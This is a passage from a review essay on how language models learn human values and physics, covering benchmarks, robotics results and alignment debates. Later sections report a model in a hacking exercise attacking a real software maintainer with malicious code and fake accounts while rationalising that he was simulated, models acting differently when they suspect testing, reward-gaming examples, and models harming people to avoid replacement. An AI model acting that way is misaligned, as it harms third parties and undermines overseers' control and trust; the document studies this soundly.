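Small changes in wording can also alter the result. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, found that models broadly shared people's preferences about whom a self-driving car should spare, but tended to take more uncompromising positions. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed that models' answers in tests of this sort can change when the options are labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", which would hardly affect a person's view of whom to spare. The tendency to answer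 "no" is a similar weakness, so researchers can't establish what a model has learned about right and wrong from a single phrasing of a dilemma.

### Whose values fill the text

Early models can show what pretraining teaches before post-training obscures it. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson et al. (2026) asked a 2021 version of GPT-3, which had little training beyond pretraining, to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures, and examined the outputs.

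GPT-3's summaries often replaced the values in the original texts. It presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty. It turned a feminist text by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice that treated men and women as different by nature, and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into a call for immigration control. Summaries of United Nations and UNESCO documents kept more of the original values. Johnson et al. suggest that wording that many countries have agreed on is harder to distort.

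Pretraining makes such changes likely, because a model that predicts text tends to continue a passage about guns the way most of its training text about guns continues. If Americans wrote most of that text, the model's summary of an Australian law can sound American. The examples are a researcher's reading of selected outputs, so they don't show how often this happened. GPT-3 was also a weak model that often misunderstood what it summarised. A newer model would probably summarise de Beauvoir correctly, although the 90-society survey suggests that its default assumptions about manners would still be closest to those of an English-speaking country.

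### Values that survive the raters

After pretraining, developers often train a reward model to score answers as people would, and use its scores to steer the chatbot's post-training. They usually build it by adapting an existing language model to predict which of two answers people prefer. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that the choice of language model makes a considerable difference to the reward model's values, so human ratings alone do not determine those values.

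The researchers studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They then looked at how each model ranked 263 words that psychologists have linked to agency (such as "success" and "freedom") or communion (such as "love" and "friends").

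Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and Gemma reward models ranked communion words higher. These medium-sized differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so the models weren't simply scoring certain words higher regardless of the question. On average, Gemma's ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words, while Llama's included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Both families therefore ranked love and friendship above success, but Gemma did so more strongly.

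The models also differed on words for moral concerns, with Llama favouring fairness and authority, and Gemma favouring care, loyalty and sanctity. This evidence is weaker because, for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher whether the question was about the best thing or the worst. This suggests that the family assigns those words a higher probability as answers to any question of this type.

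To find the source of the difference, Christian and colleagues examined the language models themselves, checking the probabilities that two small text-only models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to 82 agency and communion nouns. The same pattern appeared in the pretrained versions, before any post-training.

They also wanted to compare the models on every possible answer. If one model gives a token probability p and the other gives it q, the obvious measure is log q − log p. But this can be huge for a nonsense token that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average probability:

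score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p).

If Gemma gives "Love" a probability of 0.4 and Llama gives it 0.1, the score is 0.25 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about −0.35. A nonsense token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a trillion has a larger logarithmic gap, but its score is practically zero. When the researchers scored the post-trained versions of the two small models, "Freedom" scored highest and only a formatting mark scored lower than "Love". "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of various sizes, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

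Finally, they trained their own reward models from the two small post-trained models, using the same ratings and settings for both. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. When they varied the amount of data, they needed roughly 100,000 comparisons between answers to reduce the gap substantially. Qwen, a third model family, still differed from the other two after that many comparisons. A large gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

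Values that a model picks up before post-training can therefore outlast much human feedback. The study doesn't show which model family is closer to what people value, because the researchers didn't ask a sample of people the same questions. It also doesn't show what in the training text caused the difference, because neither company has published that text. But Llama and Gemma both learned from enormous amounts of human writing and developed different priorities, so learning from human writing does not by itself determine which human values a model favours.

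## What images, video and physical action add or distort

Writers rarely mention that a guest arrived on time or that a dropped boot hit the floor, but a camera would record both. Training on images and video might therefore supply what writers leave out about both people and objects. Physical action might add more, since a robot that lifts a boot gets immediate feedback on whether its grip was good enough. Research on objects is further along than research on people, and it shows that a model can take in images without learning much physics from them.

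### Possible and impossible events

Psychologists test what infants expect of objects by showing them seemingly impossible events, such as a ball rolling through a wall, and timing how long they look. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method for models. Its computer-generated videos, each about ten seconds long, test four expectations: that objects still exist when out of sight, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and can't pass through each other.

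The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick blocks the path, the ball should hit it and change course; otherwise it should roll straight on. The set shows both courses with and without the brick. Each course is therefore possible in one scene and impossible in the other, so a model can't succeed just by learning which movements look normal.

The majority judgment of three viewers was correct for 96% of the main videos. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best vision-language model in the study, scored 56%, where guessing would give 50%. That score is generous, because the researchers ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result.

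They also tested models that learn by predicting video, without any language. For these models, they measured how far each prediction was from what the video then showed, and treated a large error as surprise. V-JEPA, which had scored 98% on an older, simpler version of the test, scored 54% on this one. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, did best of all the models, at 58%. Bordes and colleagues think memory is part of the problem, since the new videos hide objects for longer. If so, the scores understate what the models have learned about objects that stay in view.

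### Cues that fade before the answer

A vision-language model usually has three parts. A vision encoder turns each image into lists of numbers, a projection layer converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. In *Pixels to Principles*, Ballout, Jassim and Bruni (2025) looked for the part where such models go wrong.

They mainly used GRASP, an older set of simulated videos in which, for example, a dropped ball either falls to the floor or stops in mid-air. People get about 80% of these right, but none of the models tested got more than 54%. The models could see well enough to describe simple scenes. The largest version of Qwen 2.5 VL was right 99.7% of the time about the colour, shape, movement and direction of objects in similar videos.

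The researchers then trained probes (small neural networks) to tell possible videos from impossible ones using the internal activations of nine models. A probe reached 85% accuracy on the output of one vision encoder. In all nine models, probes were less accurate on the language model's final layer than on the encoder's output, even though the prompt had explained that a ball stopping in mid-air is implausible. The projection layer usually lowered the probes' accuracy too. So the encoders had picked up physical cues that weakened before the models produced an answer.

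These probes may make the encoders look better than they are. The 4,096 videos showed only 16 scenes, so a probe could have learned where the ball normally ends up in each scene without learning anything general about gravity. The explanation also fails for the harder videos in IntPhys 2. The probes did no better than chance on them at any point in the models, so there is no sign that the encoders had found the relevant cues.

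### Stacking blocks by trial and error

Children learn about balance partly by stacking blocks and knocking them over. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-VL-8B, a small vision-language model, could learn in a similar way. They gave it images of simulated towers of two to four cubes with one cube out of place, either off-centre on top of the tower or on the floor beside it. In one task, the model had to say whether the tower would stand. In the others, it gave one number to move the misplaced cube sideways, or two numbers to move it sideways and up onto the tower.

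Some copies of the model learned by trial and error, through the same kind of reinforcement learning that developers use with physics problems. Let d be the distance between the cube's new position and the best one. In the sideways task, the reward was

20e^(−d²) if the tower was stable, and 2e^(−d²) − 2 if it wasn't.

A perfect move earned 20 points. A move that left the cube one unit from the best position earned about 7.4 points if the tower stood and lost about 1.3 if it didn't. Other copies learned only from examples of the best answer. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues expected trial and error to teach physical intuitions that would carry over to new tasks.

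Both methods worked well on the task the model had trained on, but the skills rarely carried over to other tasks. The table gives average rewards out of 20.

| Trained to move | Tested on moving | Trial and error | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top cube sideways | Top cube sideways | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Top cube sideways | Floor cube sideways | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Floor cube sideways and up | Floor cube sideways and up | 17.3 | 19.9 |
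| Floor cube sideways and up | Floor cube sideways | 5.4 | 19.3 |

A model that could centre a cube on top of a tower almost perfectly did very badly when the cube lay on the floor and had to move further. The 5.4 in the last row partly reflects formatting errors, because the model kept giving two numbers when the task asked for one. Its valid answers averaged 12.8.

Models trained to judge stability by trial and error got 94% right, and those trained on examples got 97%. On 100 photographs of real wooden towers, their accuracy fell to 60% and 59%, below the average person's. The paper gives two conflicting figures, 62% and 79%, for how accurately the model that had learned to move the top cube by trial and error judged stability. The model that had learned the same task from examples got 62%, so if the higher figure is right, trial and error helped more than examples did in this case.

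The experiment is good evidence that rewarding a small model on one narrow task teaches it little beyond that task, but much weaker evidence about learning through a body. In the main version, the model made one move per image and received a numerical reward. It never saw the tower fall, whereas a child sees which way the blocks went. The reward was also highest when the cube was centred, so a model could score well by measuring how far off-centre the cube was and moving it back by that amount, without learning why towers fall.

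The researchers also trained one version in which the model saw the results of two moves before making its own. It learned that task too, but then couldn't do the single-image version. The model didn't make the first two moves itself, so it was closer to a child watching someone else play. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues note that the benefits of interaction might appear only over long sequences of actions, or in larger models with more varied training.

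There was also a small sign of more general learning. An older Qwen model trained on moving the top cube learned to judge stability in fewer steps than a copy without that training. It had apparently learned something useful but needed a little practice with the new question to apply it.

### What robots can do now

Much stronger models have since made rapid progress with robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) tested language models on controlling a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

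GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time it tried to play a tune on a toy piano, add a number on an abacus or fit a part onto a cart. But no model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine, and the models together got five dishes into a dishwasher in 90 attempts.

Models have also become better at controlling real robots. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra attempt 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, 30 times each. It succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), two general-purpose language models rank above every system designed specifically to control robots, though most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

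Google DeepMind has taken the more specialised approach. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers with 96% success. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that a second model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and that Google did not disclose the number of attempts. According to the head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, a few weeks of post-training had greatly improved the model's performance (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). The 96% therefore measures performance after preparation for one job.

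None of these systems works from text alone. GPT-6.2 Astra had a camera, practice attempts and its own notes and code, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 also learned to produce movements. People still call such systems language models, but *Robot-Use Agents* points out that they now work with more than language. Their success can't show how much physics a model learns from reading. It doesn't show how much images helped either, because newer models also write better code and have had more training of every kind.

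*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) comes closer to isolating the value of sight. GPT-6 Astra controlled a real two-armed robot. It succeeded in 90% of attempts at a test of picking out the right object when it acted on what it saw, but in only 25% of attempts at an easier test when it chose from ready-made movements using text descriptions. The ready-made movements may have held the model back as much as the lack of sight did.

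A robot's score also depends on the software between the model and the motors. In tests before the release of GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. The controller then supplies much of the physical skill, and the model decides how to use it.

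A robot can also succeed without good predictions. If it misjudges how a boot will topple, it can see the boot lying on its side and stand it up again. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra used a cheap robot arm to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, with impressive results after five rounds. In IntPhys 2, the model has to judge the event as shown and gets no second attempt. The published IntPhys 2 scores come from models of 2025 and earlier, so GPT-6.2 Astra might do much better, but the robot results don't establish that.

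Sight can also replace some of what people learn by touch. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a man who set challenges for robots says he had expected that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. Robots learned both from video alone, after people had steered them through each task hundreds of times. These people could see and knew how peanut butter behaves, so the robots copied a skill that people had learned using all their senses.

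### Which mug to pass

Images could help with values too, because many norms concern physical things. Zhang, Ma and colleagues argue in *World Models Should Prioritize the Unification of Physical and Social Dynamics* (2025) that researchers mostly model objects and people separately, though each affects the other. A traffic forecast, for example, has to include how cars move, how stressed drivers are and which rules they respect.

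*Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) tests norms of this kind in writing. Suppose someone in a shared kitchen asks for "a mug" when one mug is clean and two have old coffee in them. She presumably means the clean one if she wants a drink, but a dirty one if she is washing up. The paper's test, SNIC, contains 9,000 such scenes based on seven norms and two conflicts between norms. A model reads a description of the scene and has to choose the object the speaker means.

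GPT-4.1, the best of 12 models, chose the expected object in 57% of scenes. When the researchers added a formal version of the scene and a list of the norms, its score rose to 99.6%, and the average for all the models rose from 44% to 71%. The formal version alone made almost no difference on average, so the improvement came from the list of norms. Abrams and colleagues conclude that models don't know these unspoken norms well but can follow them once somebody states them.

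The human data make this less convincing. The researchers showed people 120 scenes and kept the 51 in which the expected object got the most votes or tied for the most. Even in those 51, people chose the expected object alone in only half of their answers and ticked it along with other objects in another 34%. Without the list, 11 of the models chose the expected object in between 39% and 69% of the same scenes. A person who had to pick one object would score between 50% and 84%, so some of the models may have been about as good as an ordinary person.

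When a request was ambiguous, norms such as "serve with clean items" may also have helped simply by showing which answer the researchers had in mind. People didn't get the list of norms, and they might have agreed far more often if they had.

SNIC provides little evidence about vision because its descriptions already specify which mugs are dirty, so a camera would have given the models no new facts. The models lacked the relevant norm, or the habit of applying it without a reminder.

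### The same scene in words and on video

*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 1,853 questions about real first-person video clips. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and the person wearing the camera could help or keep a safe distance. The model has to pick the most appropriate of five actions and then the best reason for it. The researchers asked the same questions with the video, with a written description of the scene instead, and with neither.

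The table shows how often models got both the action and the reason right. Always choosing the same option would score 25.3% at best.

| Model | No scene | Written description | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.2% | 14.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2% | 30.7% | 45.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.1% | 36.5% | – |
| o3-mini | 15.0% | 41.5% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.1% | – | 53.7% |

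People scored 92.4%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which predicted American manners very well, scored only 47.2% here, even with the video. Predicting that people will rate an action 6 out of 9 for appropriateness is evidently a different skill from choosing what to do when safety conflicts with helpfulness and every option sounds reasonable.

The human score is high partly because the researchers removed many of the cases on which people would have disagreed. Two people checked every question, and the researchers settled any disagreements and rejected more than half of the original material. All the checkers were from the United States, so the score doesn't show that people elsewhere would choose the same actions. But these design choices can't account for the gap of nearly 40 points between people and the best model.

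Three models did much better with video than with a written description of it. Rezaei and colleagues take this as proof of a basic limit of language, which they say can't fully capture things like spatial relationships and visible emotions. But their results suggest that incomplete descriptions and less careful reasoning explain much of the gap more simply. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which wrote all the descriptions, scored 41.7% with the video and only 14.7% with its own descriptions, so it probably left out details that mattered, as people do when they write captions. Yet the text-only DeepSeek R1 scored 36.5% with the same descriptions, close to GPT-4o's score with the video. Many of the relevant facts must therefore have been in the text for a model that reasoned carefully enough to use them.

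The researchers also removed questions that models could answer without seeing the scene. This suits a test of visual understanding, but it selects the norms for which images matter most, so video would probably add less in a random sample of everyday norms.

Video didn't help most models with a third task, which was to pick out every sensible action, whether or not it was the best. GPT-4o's score fell from 66.0 with the description to 59.6 with the video, and two of the other three models tested both ways also did slightly worse. So the footage helped models find the best action, but not rule out bad ones. It can also mislead them, as when Gemini 1.5 Pro mistook one scene for a leg-press exercise and chose to support the lift.

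However, the researchers examined the reasoning behind 100 representative answers and traced more than 70% of the errors to judgements about norms and less than 25% to perception. Showing GPT-4o the five most relevant solved examples raised its score from 39.8% to 49.2%, while random examples raised it only to 41.3%. As in SNIC, a model did better when it was given the relevant norm.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the gains in robotics since then suggest that newer ones may read such scenes better. Rerunning the test could show whether they also weigh conflicting norms better.

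### Could a picture change a moral judgement?

In Rezaei and colleagues' test, the video contained more information than the description, so the change in scores doesn't show whether a model judges the same facts differently when it sees them instead of reading about them. It might, but the reasons that follow are conjecture.

A picture can't be as vague as a sentence. "A guest walked across the carpet in muddy boots" leaves out the guest's age, clothes and expression, but a photograph has to show a particular guest. A model might judge him less harshly if he looks old and frail, or more harshly if he is grinning. Some of these details would matter to people too, so a change in judgement isn't necessarily a mistake, but it would be if the model reacted to something people consider irrelevant, such as the guest's race.

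The format might also matter. Merely relabeling the options in a moral dilemma can change a model's answer, and switching from text to an image is a much bigger change. If developers mostly used written examples for moral post-training, what the model learned might transfer poorly to pictures, much as skill with a cube on a tower didn't transfer to a cube on the floor. If moral cues fade between the vision encoder and the language model, as physical ones do in GRASP, a model might miss distress on a person's face that it would have responded to in a written description.

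An experiment could separate these possibilities by presenting each dilemma as the usual short text, as an image, and as a written account of everything in the image. If the model's answers to the image and the full account match each other but differ from its answer to the short text, the extra details changed its judgement. If its answers to the image and the full account differ, the format changed its judgement. The researchers would need to repeat each question in several wordings and give the same three versions to people, whose judgements might also shift.

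### What footage of conduct might teach

Writing records everyday behavior poorly, and video might correct this. A year of video from a street corner would show how many drivers stop at an empty crossing, how close strangers stand to each other, and how many people pick up what someone else has dropped. A model trained to predict this video might learn revealed preferences, and norms that nobody can put into words, better than a model trained only on text. This is conjecture, and the evidence on physics is a reason for caution. Models trained on large amounts of video still failed to detect when a ball passed through a brick.

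Even if the model learned what people do, it might get a worse idea of what they approve of. Suppose most drivers at the crossing roll through without stopping. Text about those drivers consists mainly of complaints, traffic laws and accident reports, which convey that people ought to stop. The footage only shows them driving on, so a model could infer that rolling through is normal and therefore fine. Models have shown a bias even when their prompt described it as one, and footage usually comes without any such label.

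Robots that learn from demonstrations could pick up conduct in the same way. If the people guiding a robot through a kitchen task never wash the knife between the raw chicken and the salad, the robot will learn not to wash it either, and the recordings will contain nothing to show that this is a mistake.

Footage has gaps too. People film weddings more often than evenings at home, behave differently when they know a camera is on, and often post the parts that others will find funny or shocking. Security cameras avoid some of this, but they mostly cover shops and streets. Video can also leave out motive, as when it shows a man giving his seat to a stranger but not whether he did it out of kindness or because his own stop was next.

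Researchers could test the conjecture by training one copy of a text-only model on footage of a street corner and another copy on written accounts of similar places. They would then ask both copies what share of drivers stop at the corner and how acceptable people find it not to stop, and compare the answers with a traffic count and a survey. If footage teaches conduct at the expense of norms, the copy trained on footage should be closer to the count and further from the survey than the other copy.

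## Whether a model that knows human values also holds them

A model holds a value, in the sense that matters to people affected by the model, if that value guides what it does in unfamiliar situations. This includes times when nobody is checking and when ignoring the value would be easier. A model could learn everything people write about their values and still not meet this standard.

### Reality "bites back"

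In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, which led to a long online discussion. One commenter asked why it should be harder to make a model adopt human values than to make it understand them. The commenter reasoned that if developers can ask a model to identify those values, they can surely train it to pursue them.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that reality "bites back" when an AI system has false beliefs, but not when it has the wrong preferences. The faulty reasoning behind a false belief will probably cause mistakes in other subjects too, but a robot that doesn't care about its owner can carry boxes just as well as one that does. Training on almost any task therefore pushes a system towards accurate beliefs, while developers have to work on its preferences directly.

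Bensinger treats knowledge of what people value as a belief, and lists human psychology, including morality, alongside astrophysics and biochemistry as subjects that a system learns by reasoning well. Predicting that hosts enjoy mud would be as wrong as predicting that boots fall upwards, and pretraining would penalise both. Physics and values may therefore both be easy to know, and finding out which is easier would be weak evidence about whether a model will act on the values.

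He also explained why the complexity of values still matters if models learn them easily. A model that reasons well and knows the basics can work out other facts about the world economy, so developers don't need to teach it every one. But good reasoning won't make it want a particular kind of economy, since a good reasoner can want nearly anything. Developers therefore have to instil the goal themselves, and they have more to instil when the goal is more complicated.

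1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer, replied that this depends on how developers train the system. Developers choose the loss function, the formula that sets the penalty during training, and it can penalise bad conduct as well as bad predictions. If half of the training and test examples reward doing the right thing, training penalises wrong preferences as much as false beliefs.

Bensinger agreed that training can push a system towards a goal, but thought the push was weak in important ways. For example, developers might want a system to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe, but end up with one that wants to calculate digits of pi. If the system believes making diamonds is the best way to get what it wants, perhaps because its developers want diamonds, it will behave as they hoped and training will have nothing to correct.

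He also thinks that getting partway to the right goal doesn't help much. A system with half the skills it needs has a reason to acquire the rest, but one that values carbon atoms in general has no reason to start valuing diamonds in particular. Developers also can't penalise a system for destroying the world, because they would be dead by then.

1a3orn was unconvinced, especially about partial success, because feedback becomes more detailed as a model improves. A model that has learned not to lie, but hasn't learned that lying to Nazis is acceptable, will lose points on examples about Nazis and so learn the exception.

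1a3orn's reply works where developers have anticipated the relevant situation and can tell good conduct from bad. In physics, the world often supplies the situations and the corrections without anyone planning them. The system whose goal is to calculate pi is a harder case for 1a3orn's reply, because it does nothing wrong until its circumstances change.

### Judging outcomes and bringing them about

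MIRI's writers had long worried that a system's abilities would carry over to new situations while its good behaviour would not. In a 2024 essay, Beren Millidge gave five reasons, of varying strength, to expect the reverse. Millidge argued that judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about, so a system's judgement should hold up at least as well as its ability to act.

A reward model is often a large language model with a small extra layer, which developers put little effort into training. The layer can be small because the language model has already learned most of what the reward model needs. This fits Millidge's view that models learn human values during pretraining with almost no extra work. It also means that a reward model can inherit priorities from the language model that its developers never chose, as the Llama and Gemma reward models did.

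Millidge also points out that a judge can be cautious. If it is uncertain whether an outcome is good, it can treat the outcome as bad and usually do little harm, whereas a system pursuing a difficult goal has to take chances. But the judge can only be cautious in this way if it detects its own uncertainty.

The third reason comes from mathematics, where checking a proof is generally much easier than finding one. But proofs have exact rules for what counts as correct, while someone judging a plan to reorganise a hospital has no such rules and would have to foresee the plan's consequences.

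The other two reasons are about people. Millidge thinks most human problems come from people not knowing what they want or being unable to get it, and few come from mistaking bad situations for good ones. That seems too generous, since many people who have taken part in persecutions believed they were doing right. His last reason is that young children know what they want long before they can get it. But a girl can know that she wants the bigger slice of cake without having learned what is fair to her brother.

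These arguments compare judging with acting rather than values with physics. The same difference exists in physics, where anyone can see that a bridge has collapsed but few people can design one that will stand. If Millidge is right, a model might be a good judge of both physics and values.

Millidge left two problems open. A system that searches hard for high scores may find outcomes that the reward model overrates, which also worried Nate Soares. Millidge also did not fully understand how to instil values in the parts of a system that learn habits directly from reward instead of planning.

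A researcher at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, has since argued that good behaviour in training is less likely to carry over to new situations than ability is. Almost any training makes a model more capable, even flawed training. A model trained on Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, instead of weather records, would still learn a great deal. Good values are a much more specific outcome, and small flaws in training can favour a different one.

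Suppose a robot cleans a carpet 100,000 times in training, and its owner rates each attempt for cleanliness and speed. In 99,990 attempts, making the carpet clean and making it look clean require the same actions. In the other ten, the robot could sweep the mud under a rug, which is quicker, and the owner wouldn't notice. A robot that only wants the carpet to look clean would get slightly higher ratings than one that wants it to be clean, so training would favour the worse goal, even though the two robots would behave identically 99.99% of the time.

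The researcher adds that capable systems correct their own mistakes but not their values. If a model has picked up the false rule that answers to problems with logarithms usually start with a 2, and uses it to simulate a bridge in a storm, the results will make no sense, so the model will look for the error and fix it. A model that has learned to be nice and also to make people depend on it may notice the second tendency, but whether it tries to remove that tendency depends on what it already wants. It might try if it wanted to have whatever values its developers intended, but they would have to instil that desire first.

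Millidge and the Goodfire researcher could both be right, because Millidge is writing about what a system can judge and the researcher about which values it holds. Developers could use one model's knowledge of human values to score another model's conduct, which might supply some of the outside correction that the researcher thinks values lack. They would have to keep scoring, and the judging model would have to be able to detect hidden misconduct.

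### An attack that the model called harmful

An incident in July 2026 provides unusually direct evidence that a model can give the right answer about harm and act against it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network in a hacking exercise, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

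In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. During long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, replaced its misleading wording, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it about the maintainer.

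With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. Because the instruction usually stopped Mythos 5 and the facts that made the attack wrong never did, its restraint looks more like obedience than concern for the maintainer.

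Of the other six models in this comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also often attacked when they said, in answer to a separate question, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on which question the researchers asked. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, only Mythos 5 and two older Claude models clearly contradicted their answers by attacking.

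One possible explanation is that the models seldom considered the question about harm while working. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. This would resemble the gap that Chlapanis and colleagues found between recognising feelings when asked and mentioning them unprompted, but with more serious consequences.

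But in other runs the models did think about harm and went ahead, often after concluding that the people involved were simulated. Mythos 5's arguments were poor. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also gave this answer more often the longer it worked on the task.

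Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they had little information about the training and describe their evidence as indirect. If they are right, Bensinger's contrast needs a qualification, because training may encourage false beliefs that help to earn a reward, even though it corrects those that get in the way. The false belief that the maintainer was simulated, for example, made it easier to continue the task.

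The researchers also built 100 simulated exercises to measure how common such attacks were. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it didn't proceed.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
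| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be too difficult, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier. These two scores are a small example of Bensinger's point that the same good behaviour can have different causes. GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret because it stated in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were made up, so it may have thought nobody could be hurt.

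The low scores of the newer Claude models may also reflect suspicion of being tested, rather than better values. These models suspected a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which considered the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from models recognising the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

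All of this evidence comes from hacking exercises with safeguards switched off, and it relies on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour. Still, it is strong evidence that a model may do something even when it can correctly describe it as harmful.

### Explaining the reasons before training the behaviour

If a model already knows a great deal about human values, developers might get it to act on them by connecting that knowledge to its training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested a way to do this in *Model Spec Midtraining*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. Some developers write a specification, which describes how a model should behave, and then fine-tune the model on example conversations that follow it. The researchers added a stage before fine-tuning in which the model trains on many artificial documents that discuss the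 specification and the reasons behind it.

A set of examples usually fits more than one value, as with the clean carpet, and the extra stage addresses this problem. To illustrate it, the researchers used two copies of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model. They trained one copy on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, as a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained the same preferences as a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese.

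The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The conversations contained nothing about buses or trade, so each copy had to extend the value using what it had already learned. The first copy, for example, almost certainly relied on pretraining for information about which kinds of transport are affordable.

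The researchers then tried the method on a more serious problem. In their test, a model handles a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The specification included an explanation of how fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement. The training conversations were short question-and-answer exchanges, quite unlike the test.

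With both stages, the rate of harmful behaviour fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. An existing method that trains on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. The documents and conversations together worked better than either alone. A model that has read about how it should behave still needs practice, but the practice is much more effective once the model knows the reasons. In some comparisons, adding the documents gave a similar result with 40 to 60 times fewer training conversations.

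They also compared three specifications built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added more detailed rules, and the third explained the values behind the five rules. Both additions improved the models' behaviour. Qwen2.5-32B sometimes reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions, which resembles Mythos 5's convenient arguments about the maintainer. It did so 20% of the time with only the five rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

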